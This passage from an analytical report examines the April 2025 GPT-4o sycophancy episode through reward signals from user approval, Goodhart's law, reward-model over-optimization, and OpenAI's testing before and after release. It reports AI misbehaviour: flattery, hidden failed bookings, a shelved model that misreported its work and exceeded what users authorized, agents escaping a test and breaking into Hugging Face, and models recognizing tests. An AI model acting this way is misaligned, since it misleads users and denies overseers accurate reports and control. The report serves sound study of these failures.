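| | Simulated thumbs (2024) | Meta's hearts (2025) | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of approval | Simulated users, exploitable by design | Users of Meta AI | Users of ChatGPT |
| Competing reward signals | None in the main runs | Helpfulness and safety | Several, with unpublished weights |
| Main change | Encouragement of harm, deception, extreme agreement | Cheerful tone, needless goodbyes | Flattery and validation |
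| Sycophancy tests | Often showed no change | Not run | None before launch |

Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and GPT-4o changed at a similar speed, becoming noticeably worse between two releases four weeks apart. OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning it did in that time, so the sudden change is consistent with training on approval but doesn't rule out other causes.

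Benchmarks also failed to reveal the problem in both cases, but the similarity is limited because Williams and colleagues ran sycophancy tests that missed what their models had learned, while OpenAI ran none before launch. Nobody knows whether a standard test would have detected the sycophancy in the April update.

The clearest difference is that a model that harms only 2% of its users looks normal to everyone else, whereas GPT-4o flattered so many people, including those who were joking or testing it, that complaints spread within a weekend. This looks more like the result of many users mildly preferring warmth, which would push answers in the same direction almost everywhere, than the exploitation of a vulnerable few. In this respect, Meta's cheerful chatbot and the models that learned to agree about politics are better comparisons than the therapy chatbot.

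GPT-4o may also have treated vulnerable users worse than others, but public complaints are a poor guide to this because people who wanted a harmful belief confirmed had little reason to complain when it was. Williams and colleagues warned in 2024 that memory could let a chatbot behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile, and the April update included changes to memory. No published analysis of the April model compares its answers to different kinds of user.

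The other important difference is the mixture of reward signals. The simulated-thumbs experiments had nothing like OpenAI's primary reward signal to overcome, so they show what approval can teach a model when little else opposes it. Meta's test shows approval gaining ground against other goals. Neither measures how sycophancy changes as the weight on user approval rises and the other signals stay in place, which is the measurement most needed to test OpenAI's explanation.

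## Is the episode a case of Goodhart's law?

When Han and colleagues gave hearts more weight in training, Meta's chatbot earned more hearts and became less helpful. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. People usually quote a simpler version, which came from Strathern in 1997, according to *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018): when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The same paper gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

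*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more strictly, as occurring when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. The April update meets this definition only if thumbs feedback had been a reasonable guide to good answers until OpenAI trained on it, and stopped being one because of that training. OpenAI said the feedback had been useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. Whether training then broke the relationship depends on what a thumbs-up was supposed to indicate.

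### The chain from a click to the user's interests

A thumbs-up is several steps away from what OpenAI presumably wants, which is for ChatGPT to serve its users well. If OpenAI trained a reward model on the clicks, as Chen's remarks suggest but do not confirm, then reinforcement learning aimed at a predicted thumbs-up. Each item in this chain is a proxy for the next:

| Proxy | What it stands for | How the two can come apart |
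|---|---|---|
| Predicted thumbs-up | Actual thumbs-up | The reward model misjudges answers unlike those it learned from |
| Actual thumbs-up | Approval in the moment | Few users click, and they may differ from the rest |
| Approval in the moment | Lasting satisfaction | Compliments grow stale, or the advice turns out badly |
| Lasting satisfaction | The user's interests | The user stays content with a chatbot that confirms a false belief |

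On 29 April, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, treating the problem as a gap between approval in the moment and lasting satisfaction. Its remedy, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, would address only that gap. It would not help a user who stays satisfied for months with a chatbot that harms them. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people in two experiments who became less willing to make amends after encountering a sycophantic AI were also more likely to say they would use it again. A company that measured lasting satisfaction by return visits would have counted them as successes.

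Some users were still devoted to GPT-4o nearly two years after its release. Fortune (2026) quotes one who wrote that most models say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. Nobody has shown that the devoted users were the ones harmed, but users' lasting attachment to a model still seems to be weak evidence that it is good for them.

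### Did training exploit a faulty prediction?

One possible failure is that the reward model, having learned from clicks on earlier answers, might have overrated some kinds of flattery. Reinforcement learning would then have trained the model to give more of those answers, raising predicted approval while actual approval stalled or fell. Researchers call this reward-model over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), two and a half years before the update.

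Human ratings cost too much for this kind of experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

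The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the trained model's distance from its base policy, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probability distributions. The constants α and β come from fitting the data, so this β is not the optimization pressure β in the earlier formulas.

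By calculus, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. The entire gain is gone by about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. If β were 0.4 instead, the score would peak at 1.79 when d is 4.48.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. OpenAI could therefore have run into the problem even if it trained on the clicks directly. The same formula fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the formula.

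El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of over-optimizing a measure depends on how the mismatch between the measure and the goal is distributed. Over-optimizing may be useless for the goal or harmful to it, and harm is more likely when the mismatch has a long tail, meaning that extreme cases are not vanishingly rare. The invented signal that gave 1% of flattering answers an enormous score is a simple example of how a few extreme scores can mislead.

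*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the number of comparisons sets the limit, optimizing harder brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, closely matched the theory.

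Because of the logarithm, more data raise the limit slowly. Going from one million comparisons to ten million would raise it by only about 8%. OpenAI presumably had so many clicks that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the April episode, but even that many clicks would not have let it optimize without limit.

### Or did training pursue the wrong target?

Gao and colleagues pointed out a second gap: labels can also differ from what people really want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to match their intent. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiment could not measure this gap because the gold model defined the truth, so its judgements could not be wrong.

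In ChatGPT's case, the reward model might have predicted users' clicks accurately, but the clicks might have been the wrong target. Approval would then have risen as intended while users' interests suffered.

These two explanations imply different results when real users try the model. Users in the A/B test should have been unimpressed by HH if the reward model had overrated flattery, but should have liked it if the reward model had predicted their reactions correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Meta's experiment with hearts had a similar result. The wrong-target explanation therefore fits the April update better, though several features of the A/B test weaken this inference.

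OpenAI said that only a "small number" of users took part in the trial. With 500 million weekly users, even 0.1% would have been 500,000 people, enough to measure average approval quite precisely. OpenAI also chose HH from a handful of versions, and the winner of such a comparison tends to be partly lucky. If five versions were equally good, the winner would on average score about 1.2 standard errors above its true value, which is a small distortion in a large trial.

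The trial was also short. OpenAI has not published its length, but GG had been the default for only four weeks when HH replaced it. Users may have enjoyed HH partly because its manner was new, and some might have tired of it in another month. But a thumbs-up is a reaction in the moment. If novelty inflated users' first reactions, their ratings were probably a poor measure of lasting satisfaction, and the reward model could still have predicted those ratings correctly.

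The attempt to improve HH's science and coding is a more serious problem for the inference, because users might have disliked the flattery and still preferred HH overall. In that case, the thumbs signal could have been a poor measure of their preferences without the trial showing it. Breaking down the trial's results by type of conversation would help to test this.

OpenAI also has not said how users rated HH in the two days after the release, when it was monitoring their feedback. If HH's thumbs ratings fell below GG's then, a faulty prediction would look more likely. The complaints on social media cannot settle the question, because a minority of annoyed users can complain loudly while the average rating goes up.

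The wrong-target explanation is better supported, but the evidence for it comes from a single trial of a model that differed from its predecessor in many ways.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect was it?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can separate it from its goal, and the evidence from April 2025 supports some more than others.

In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy inevitably also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal. Gao and colleagues worked out the simplest case, where the proxy equals the goal plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the goal accounts for three quarters of the variation in the proxy, three quarters of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the goal. The thumbs signal must have contained noise, since people misclick and their moods affect their ratings. But in this simple case, more optimization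 never makes the result worse on the goal, so noise alone cannot explain why OpenAI had to withdraw the model.

The extremal variant occurs when optimization pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues thought this was mainly responsible for the fall in their gold scores. Their example was a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. Warmth may work the same way. An encouraging sentence often improves an answer, and users had presumably rated many mildly encouraging answers but few as gushing as HH's.

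The trial counts against this explanation of the clicks, because users who saw HH's own answers still approved. It remains a plausible explanation of the harm to users' interests, since a little encouragement can help a person but a lot of flattery can mislead them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes extremal effects as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. GPT-4o's change between two releases is consistent with that.

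In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Good answers earn thumbs-ups, but so do compliments, so a model can get more thumbs-ups without giving better answers. This variant seems closest to what happened. Annotators' choices and users' ratings both favour agreement somewhat, trial users liked HH, and its praise for the soggy cereal café did little except please the user.

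Manheim and Garrabrant call a case of Goodhart's law "causal" only when someone intervenes in the system. When someone merely selects on a proxy that has an extra, overlooked cause, they classify the result as regressional or extremal. Training, at least in its ideal form, resembles selection because it only makes some of the base policy's possible answers likelier than others. By their definitions, the flattery might therefore be regressional or extremal rather than causal.

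The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires an agent with goals of its own. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A chatbot that flatters because training rewards thumbs-ups seems only superficially similar, since nothing public suggests that GPT-4o had its own goals or understood how OpenAI was scoring it. The chatbots that learned to hide failed bookings in experiments by Williams and colleagues are a closer fit, though they too may simply have repeated what had earned approval.

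Some people would use the term "Goodhart's law" more narrowly. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Neither objection matters much here, because the causal and extremal variants give the best support for calling the April episode a case of Goodhart's law.

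### Was it only a badly set weight?

Chen's remark about incorrectly balanced signals suggests a simpler description of the episode, in which OpenAI gave one signal too much weight, got the behavior it had rewarded, and corrected the weight. Engineers would call this ordinary misspecification and would not need Goodhart's law to explain it.

The two descriptions are compatible. *Embedded Agency* describes Goodhart's law as optimization amplifying small differences between what people say they want and what they really want. A wrong weight is one such difference, and the harm it does depends on how hard the developer optimizes. In the earlier worked example, the same badly balanced reward did little harm under weak optimization and a great deal under strong optimization.

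The objection would succeed if the thumbs signal had never favoured flattery and had only diluted the primary reward signal. In that case no proxy would have collapsed, and OpenAI would only have weakened a useful check. The evidence on users' ratings makes this less likely but does not rule it out. "Collapse" may be too strong a word anyway, because OpenAI kept training with thumbs feedback after the rollback and so evidently thought it still carried useful information.

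### Whose goal did the proxy miss?

Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal, and people disagree about what the goal should be. Many users valued GPT-4o's warmth, and some mourned it. If they wanted warmth, perhaps the thumbs ratings measured the goal correctly and the critics had different tastes. OpenAI conceded in its first post that a single default personality could not suit everyone.

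Manheim and Garrabrant's definition refers to the goal that the optimizer intends. OpenAI was the optimizer, and its published Model Spec set the goal that the model should be a firm sounding board and not flatter users. The update failed by that standard, regardless of what users preferred.

It is harder to defend the claim that the update harmed every user's own interests. The claim is easy to accept for someone with an eating disorder who receives affirmations for starving. For someone who enjoys hearing that their haiku is wonderful, it depends on whether honest criticism would have served them better, and reasonable people can disagree about that. A chatbot could also be warm without agreeing falsely, for example by comforting someone affectionately while telling them that their plan will lose $30,000. But feedback clicks may not distinguish warmth from false agreement well, so users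 who want warmth may get false agreement too.

### Is sycophancy a failure of the reward at all?

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy reflects the preferences in the training data, and that a reward model that learns them has not failed. They contrast this with tasks such as programming, where a test can check the answer and a reward that favoured wrong answers would be a specification failure. A reward model trained on preferences is supposed to learn what people prefer, so if raters prefer agreement, a perfect reward model will score agreement higher.

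Shapira and colleagues' argument applies to the link between people's judgements and the reward model, so it does not deny that something went wrong with the measurement. It supports the view that approval itself was the wrong target, and it shows that sycophancy can increase without over-optimization of a faulty reward model. It cannot show that OpenAI avoided over-optimization, because the theory assumes unlimited data and so leaves out the errors that over-optimization exploits. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such errors could change the effects they predict.

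### Did anyone predict it?

The best-known early description is in Cotra (2021), *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on the blog Cold Takes that September. She asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial, where a sycophant who only wants to please the child, or a schemer with other plans, can do as well as a saint.

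Cotra wrote that sycophant models "single-mindedly pursue human approval", and that evaluators would sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looked good. One of her examples is a financial adviser that learns to put customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the schemes appear to earn excellent returns. Georgetown Law applied her definition to the April update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries quoted the same phrase.

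She correctly predicted that training on the approval of fallible judges would produce models that please people at the expense of their long-term good. But she was mainly worried about far more powerful systems, which might cover up bad news or tamper with the cameras people use to check on them. GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users were mocking it within two days, and nobody has shown that the model had approval as a goal in her sense. She also didn't say when such models would appear or how likely they were.

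A correct prediction should raise confidence in a theory more when the outcome would have been less likely if the theory were false. Suppose a serious public case of sycophancy had a 50% chance of occurring by 2025 if training on approval strongly promotes sycophancy, and a 20% chance otherwise. Seeing one would then multiply the odds on the theory by 2.5, raising a starting probability of 50% to about 71%. These numbers are invented, but 20% is not unreasonably high, because chatbots could become noticeably sycophantic for other reasons. Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy in the models they studied was present before preference training began.

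Cotra's prediction also had no deadline. Few people would have counted it against her if April 2025 had passed without such an episode, so the prediction deserves only limited credit for coming true. Her description may have influenced the diagnosis too. Employees and journalists already had a theory about approval and a word for the result, which could have made them readier to accept user feedback as the cause.

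The episode also bears on a disagreement Cotra described between optimists and pessimists about AI. Optimists expect developers to notice and solve problems in weaker models before the models become dangerous. Pessimists expect few chances to practise on the hardest problems, such as deliberate deception. Optimists can point out that OpenAI found and withdrew a sycophantic model within days. Pessimists can reply that OpenAI found the problem only after release and might have missed subtler flattery.

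Her prediction gives almost no help in identifying which source of approval in GPT-4o's training caused the sycophancy, because she would have expected it from thumbs-ups, side-by-side choices and paid raters alike. It supports the general idea that training on approval encourages flattery much more strongly than it supports OpenAI's suspicion about the signal the company added in April.

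## Why did the tests before release not stop the update?

By April 2025, the idea that training on approval makes models sycophantic was more than three years old, and OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". It tested HH in several ways before release, but none of its formal tests measured sycophancy, and it overruled the staff who noticed that something was wrong.

### Offline and safety evaluations

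Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful a model will be. OpenAI says HH's results "generally looked good", especially on the tests of behaviour.

The model did well on tests of behaviour even though it was so sycophantic, so those tests must have measured something else. OpenAI has not explained how it scored personality. If the graders rated how friendly or engaging an answer was, flattery would have raised the score. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that work into a required test for new models.

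The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. Sycophancy usually harms people with no bad intentions, such as someone who is excited about a poor investment. OpenAI also tested high-stakes topics such as suicide and health, which are closer to the case of the user who posed as having an eating disorder, but it has not published the prompts.

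Even if OpenAI had measured sycophancy, the score might not have stopped the update. The company already measured hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but it used those scores mainly to track progress, not to block launches. Its other safety work included tests for catastrophic capabilities and attacks by hired or internal testers, but OpenAI reserved this work for frontier models and risky new products. A revision of GPT-4o's personality probably did not qualify for it.

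The tests also helped HH reach the trial with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose the handful of versions for that trial from those that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

### Expert spot checks

Before each launch, OpenAI's experts talk to the new model to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. The company informally calls this a "vibe check", and in April it caught such a problem.

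Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

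Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and the people deciding on the launch heard only about tone. The reporters do not say who read the channel. Over-the-top validation is a form of sycophancy, so a complaint about HH's tone may have been a complaint about sycophancy. The team had spent years turning ChatGPT from a cautious assistant into a friendlier one, so it was not hostile to warmth.

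### What the A/B test counted

In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the version called HH to the others and were more likely to return to it daily.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues could not see why this mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

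The trial was not an independent check on HH, because it counted thumbs feedback, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. Any flattery the model had learned from that feedback would also have improved its results in the trial. Side-by-side choices and return visits are different measures, but they also depend on whether people like the chatbot.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 70% of the rated answers from GG got a thumbs-up and 73% of those from HH did. The three-point difference might come entirely from HH being better at coding, or flattery might have added five points while worse advice took away two. The trial result would be the same either way, so OpenAI would need another measure to distinguish the two cases.

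The trial could still have revealed slow or garbled answers, or a reward model that predicted users' clicks badly, but not a difference between what users approved of and what was good for them.

OpenAI also used the trial to choose between candidates, which optimized for user approval a second time. If five versions differ only in how much they flatter, and users like flattery even slightly, the most flattering version will win a large enough trial.

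### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

The update had good scores and a successful trial with users, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The decision to release the update despite testers' doubts was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Testers may have noticed something odd in many earlier updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that waited until everyone was satisfied would release very little. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had raised similar doubts. It did say that its review of general model behaviour was less formal than its review of safety risks, so there was probably no rule for how much weight to give those doubts.

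But the trial was a poor reason to discount the testers. Suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that testers object to 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. An objection then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to 25%. If 70% of sycophantic updates win their trials, because people like flattery, but only 50% of the others do, a win raises the chance further, to about 32%. These numbers are invented, but a win raises the chance of sycophancy whenever flattery helps a model win. The good trial result was a reason to think users would like HH, but also a slight reason to worry more about what the testers had noticed.

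### A simple test for sycophancy

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without involving any users. One method is to ask a model the same question twice, reversing only the view that the user states. For example, the user could describe a plan for a café and be convinced that it will work in one version and that it will fail in the other. The model should give the same verdict on the plan both times.

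A person or another model reads both answers in each pair and records whether the verdict moved towards the user. The sycophancy rate is the share of pairs in which it did. Some verdicts will change by chance, because chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next. Chance should move verdicts against the user about as often as towards the user, so the tester can subtract the share of pairs in which the verdict moved against the user. If the verdict moved towards the user in 14% of pairs and against the user in 4%, the corrected rate is 10%.

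The test doesn't need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 10% to 20%, this is 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 pairs. Smaller rises need more.

| Rate in the old model | Rate in the new model | Pairs needed per model |
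|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 13.2% | 120 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |

The first row uses the rates from the earlier worked example, before and after the developer added a thumbs signal at half weight. Correcting for chance would raise all of these numbers somewhat.

Two models answering 200 pairs of prompts would produce 800 answers. A person spending five minutes on each could grade them all in about 67 hours, and a model could do it in far less time. That amount of work was no obstacle for a company with 500 million weekly users.

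Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not have one. OpenAI was already working on such tests in April 2025, and it mainly concluded from the episode that it had to finish them sooner.

A paired test might still have missed part of the problem, because it detects verdicts that change to suit the user but not flattery given to every user. If HH told both the confident café owner and the doubtful one that they had brilliant instincts, and gave the same verdict on the plan, it would pass. To catch this, a grader would also have to compare how much HH and GG praised the user in reply to the same prompt. The choice of prompts matters too, since the manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval often showed no change on standard sycophancy tests,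 which used quiz questions and poems. A test written in early 2025 would have taken little effort, but it would have had to include the personal and emotional conversations in which HH behaved worst.

### The sycophancy score for GPT-5

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks, improve its trials, tell users about updates and their known limitations, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

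OpenAI kept the first promise within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with GPT-5 in August, gives two kinds of results on sycophancy. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and could elicit a bad answer. The online measurement estimated how common sycophancy was from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests.

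| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in early A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | Baseline |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not given |

OpenAI still tried the new model on real users, but this time it also measured how often the answers were sycophantic, which fixed the main weakness of the April trial.

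OpenAI didn't explain what a score of 0.145 means, for instance whether 14.5% of answers were sycophantic. The baseline was the GPT-4o of summer 2025, not the April update (HH), so the card doesn't show how sycophantic that update was.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible remedy, but it partly recreates the problem with the April trial. If the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test score, the test would miss the same kinds of flattery that the training missed. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* similarly warns that, in the long term, training against the measured behaviour could produce sycophancy that people do not notice, though it accepts that forcing out the obnoxious kind was a large improvement.

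### Independent measurements

Outside researchers can avoid this problem by using their own graders. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A third model played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of psychosis or mania, or had a pseudoscientific idea to explore. Research assistants graded every answer for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help.

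In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. OpenAI's own results were similar, with sycophancy falling by 69% to 75%, which means GPT-4o was three to four times as sycophantic as GPT-5. The two measures cover different behaviours and conversations, so the close match is partly luck, but it is good evidence that the improvement was real and not just something OpenAI's grader had come to favour.

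GPT-5 was still far from candid. Its sycophancy score averaged nearly one per turn, and it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. This doesn't mean that it flattered ordinary users in almost every answer, because the researchers chose prompts likely to provoke bad behaviour. Their main measure also scores each instance from 1 to 3 for strength, so an average near one could come from one strong instance every three turns. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours.

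The second part of the study matters more for how to test a chatbot. Most researchers don't use the ChatGPT website. They send prompts through the API, a connection for software developers, because it's easier to automate. OpenAI offers API versions of its chat models so that outsiders can evaluate them, but Kirgis and colleagues got different results from the two routes:

- GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. On the website, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often.
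- GPT-5 differed less, and in the other direction. It behaved somewhat worse on the website than through the API.

The difference between API and website results changes direction from one model to another, so researchers can't correct API results with a simple adjustment. OpenAI can add a system prompt and other layers to the website, which may explain the difference. A model that passes a test on its own may therefore behave differently in the product. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely.

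Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with those another benchmark had collected in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. They present this as a warning that a model can change while its name stays the same. The results probably changed because OpenAI had just updated the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new version of ChatGPT's default model, launched on 3 October and trained with advice from more than 170 mental health experts to respond better to users in distress. If the API version received the same update, the two tests measured different models.

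Later results point the same way, though most are second hand. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found safety changes in GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. Delusions and dependence are the most dangerous results of a chatbot that agrees too readily, but these findings don't show whether the newer models also give franker opinions on haiku and business plans.

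### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI seems to have become less open about ordinary sycophancy since GPT-5. The tables of contents in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT's default models, list no sycophancy evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health, hallucination and alignment. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers can't use these reports to compare the newer models with GPT-5 on sycophancy.

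The closest published measure is emotional reliance, which OpenAI added to its standard safety tests in October 2025. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and tries to draw it into bad behaviour, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A model can pass this test and still praise everything users show it. In the August 2026 results, the previous default model scored 98.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, and OpenAI did not consider the difference significant.

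The same report shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. On conversations about self-harm, the share of compliant messages fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which tripled the share of failures. The change was statistically significant, but OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers and that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

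This resembles April 2025, when one test pointed to a problem, a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI launched. But the 2026 trial was a better check, because it counted undesirable answers instead of measuring how much users liked the answers. Undesirable answers are rare, but OpenAI can measure them because ChatGPT has so many users. If one answer in 10,000 were undesirable, a trial with about 80,000 answers per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to three in 10,000. The reliability of the result depends on the size of the trial and the quality of the grader, and OpenAI gives neither in the report.

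OpenAI has also developed a way to test a model on realistic conversations without showing it to users. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write a replacement. A monitoring model then flagged misbehaviour. OpenAI reports 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used anonymized user traffic in a similar way to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content.

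The method would have suited the April update. OpenAI could have taken conversations that users had held with GG, had HH write the last answer, and counted how often each model flattered the user. Users would not have seen HH, and their approval would not have affected the count. But the method would not have shown how HH behaved over a whole conversation, because GG would have written all the earlier answers. Another weakness is that newer models sometimes recognize a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

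OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate better. Its release notes said little about the April 2025 update, but in August 2026 it published a report on a routine update and included the worse self-harm result. It is less clear what happened to the alpha phase, which OpenAI had promised only "in some cases". The safety sections of the May and August reports mention experiments with users, but no test that users could choose to join. Outsiders also can't tell whether expert testers now have more influence.

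### Has bad behaviour stopped a release since?

OpenAI has held back a model over safety concerns at least once. In late September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it described its work to users.

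In 2026 OpenAI gave up a more capable model to do this. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished. OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2025 with HH, which brought improvements in science and coding, and launched it despite doubts about its behaviour.

But the 2026 decision is limited evidence that OpenAI would now stop another HH. A model that exceeds its authority can damage other people's computer systems. OpenAI also had test results that showed the problem, and it was already under scrutiny because its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A flattering chatbot is a harder case because the harm is less visible and users may like the model more for flattering them.

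The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

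## Could something other than the thumbs signal have caused it?

The thumbs signal was one of several changes in HH, the April update. The others could have raised sycophancy on their own or added to the signal's effect. Each would have left somewhat different traces, and the public evidence makes some unlikely to be the main cause.

### The system prompt

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the night of 27 April. Willison (2025) compared the old and new versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, using copies from a user known for extracting hidden prompts. In the old prompt, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". In the new one, it asked the model to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

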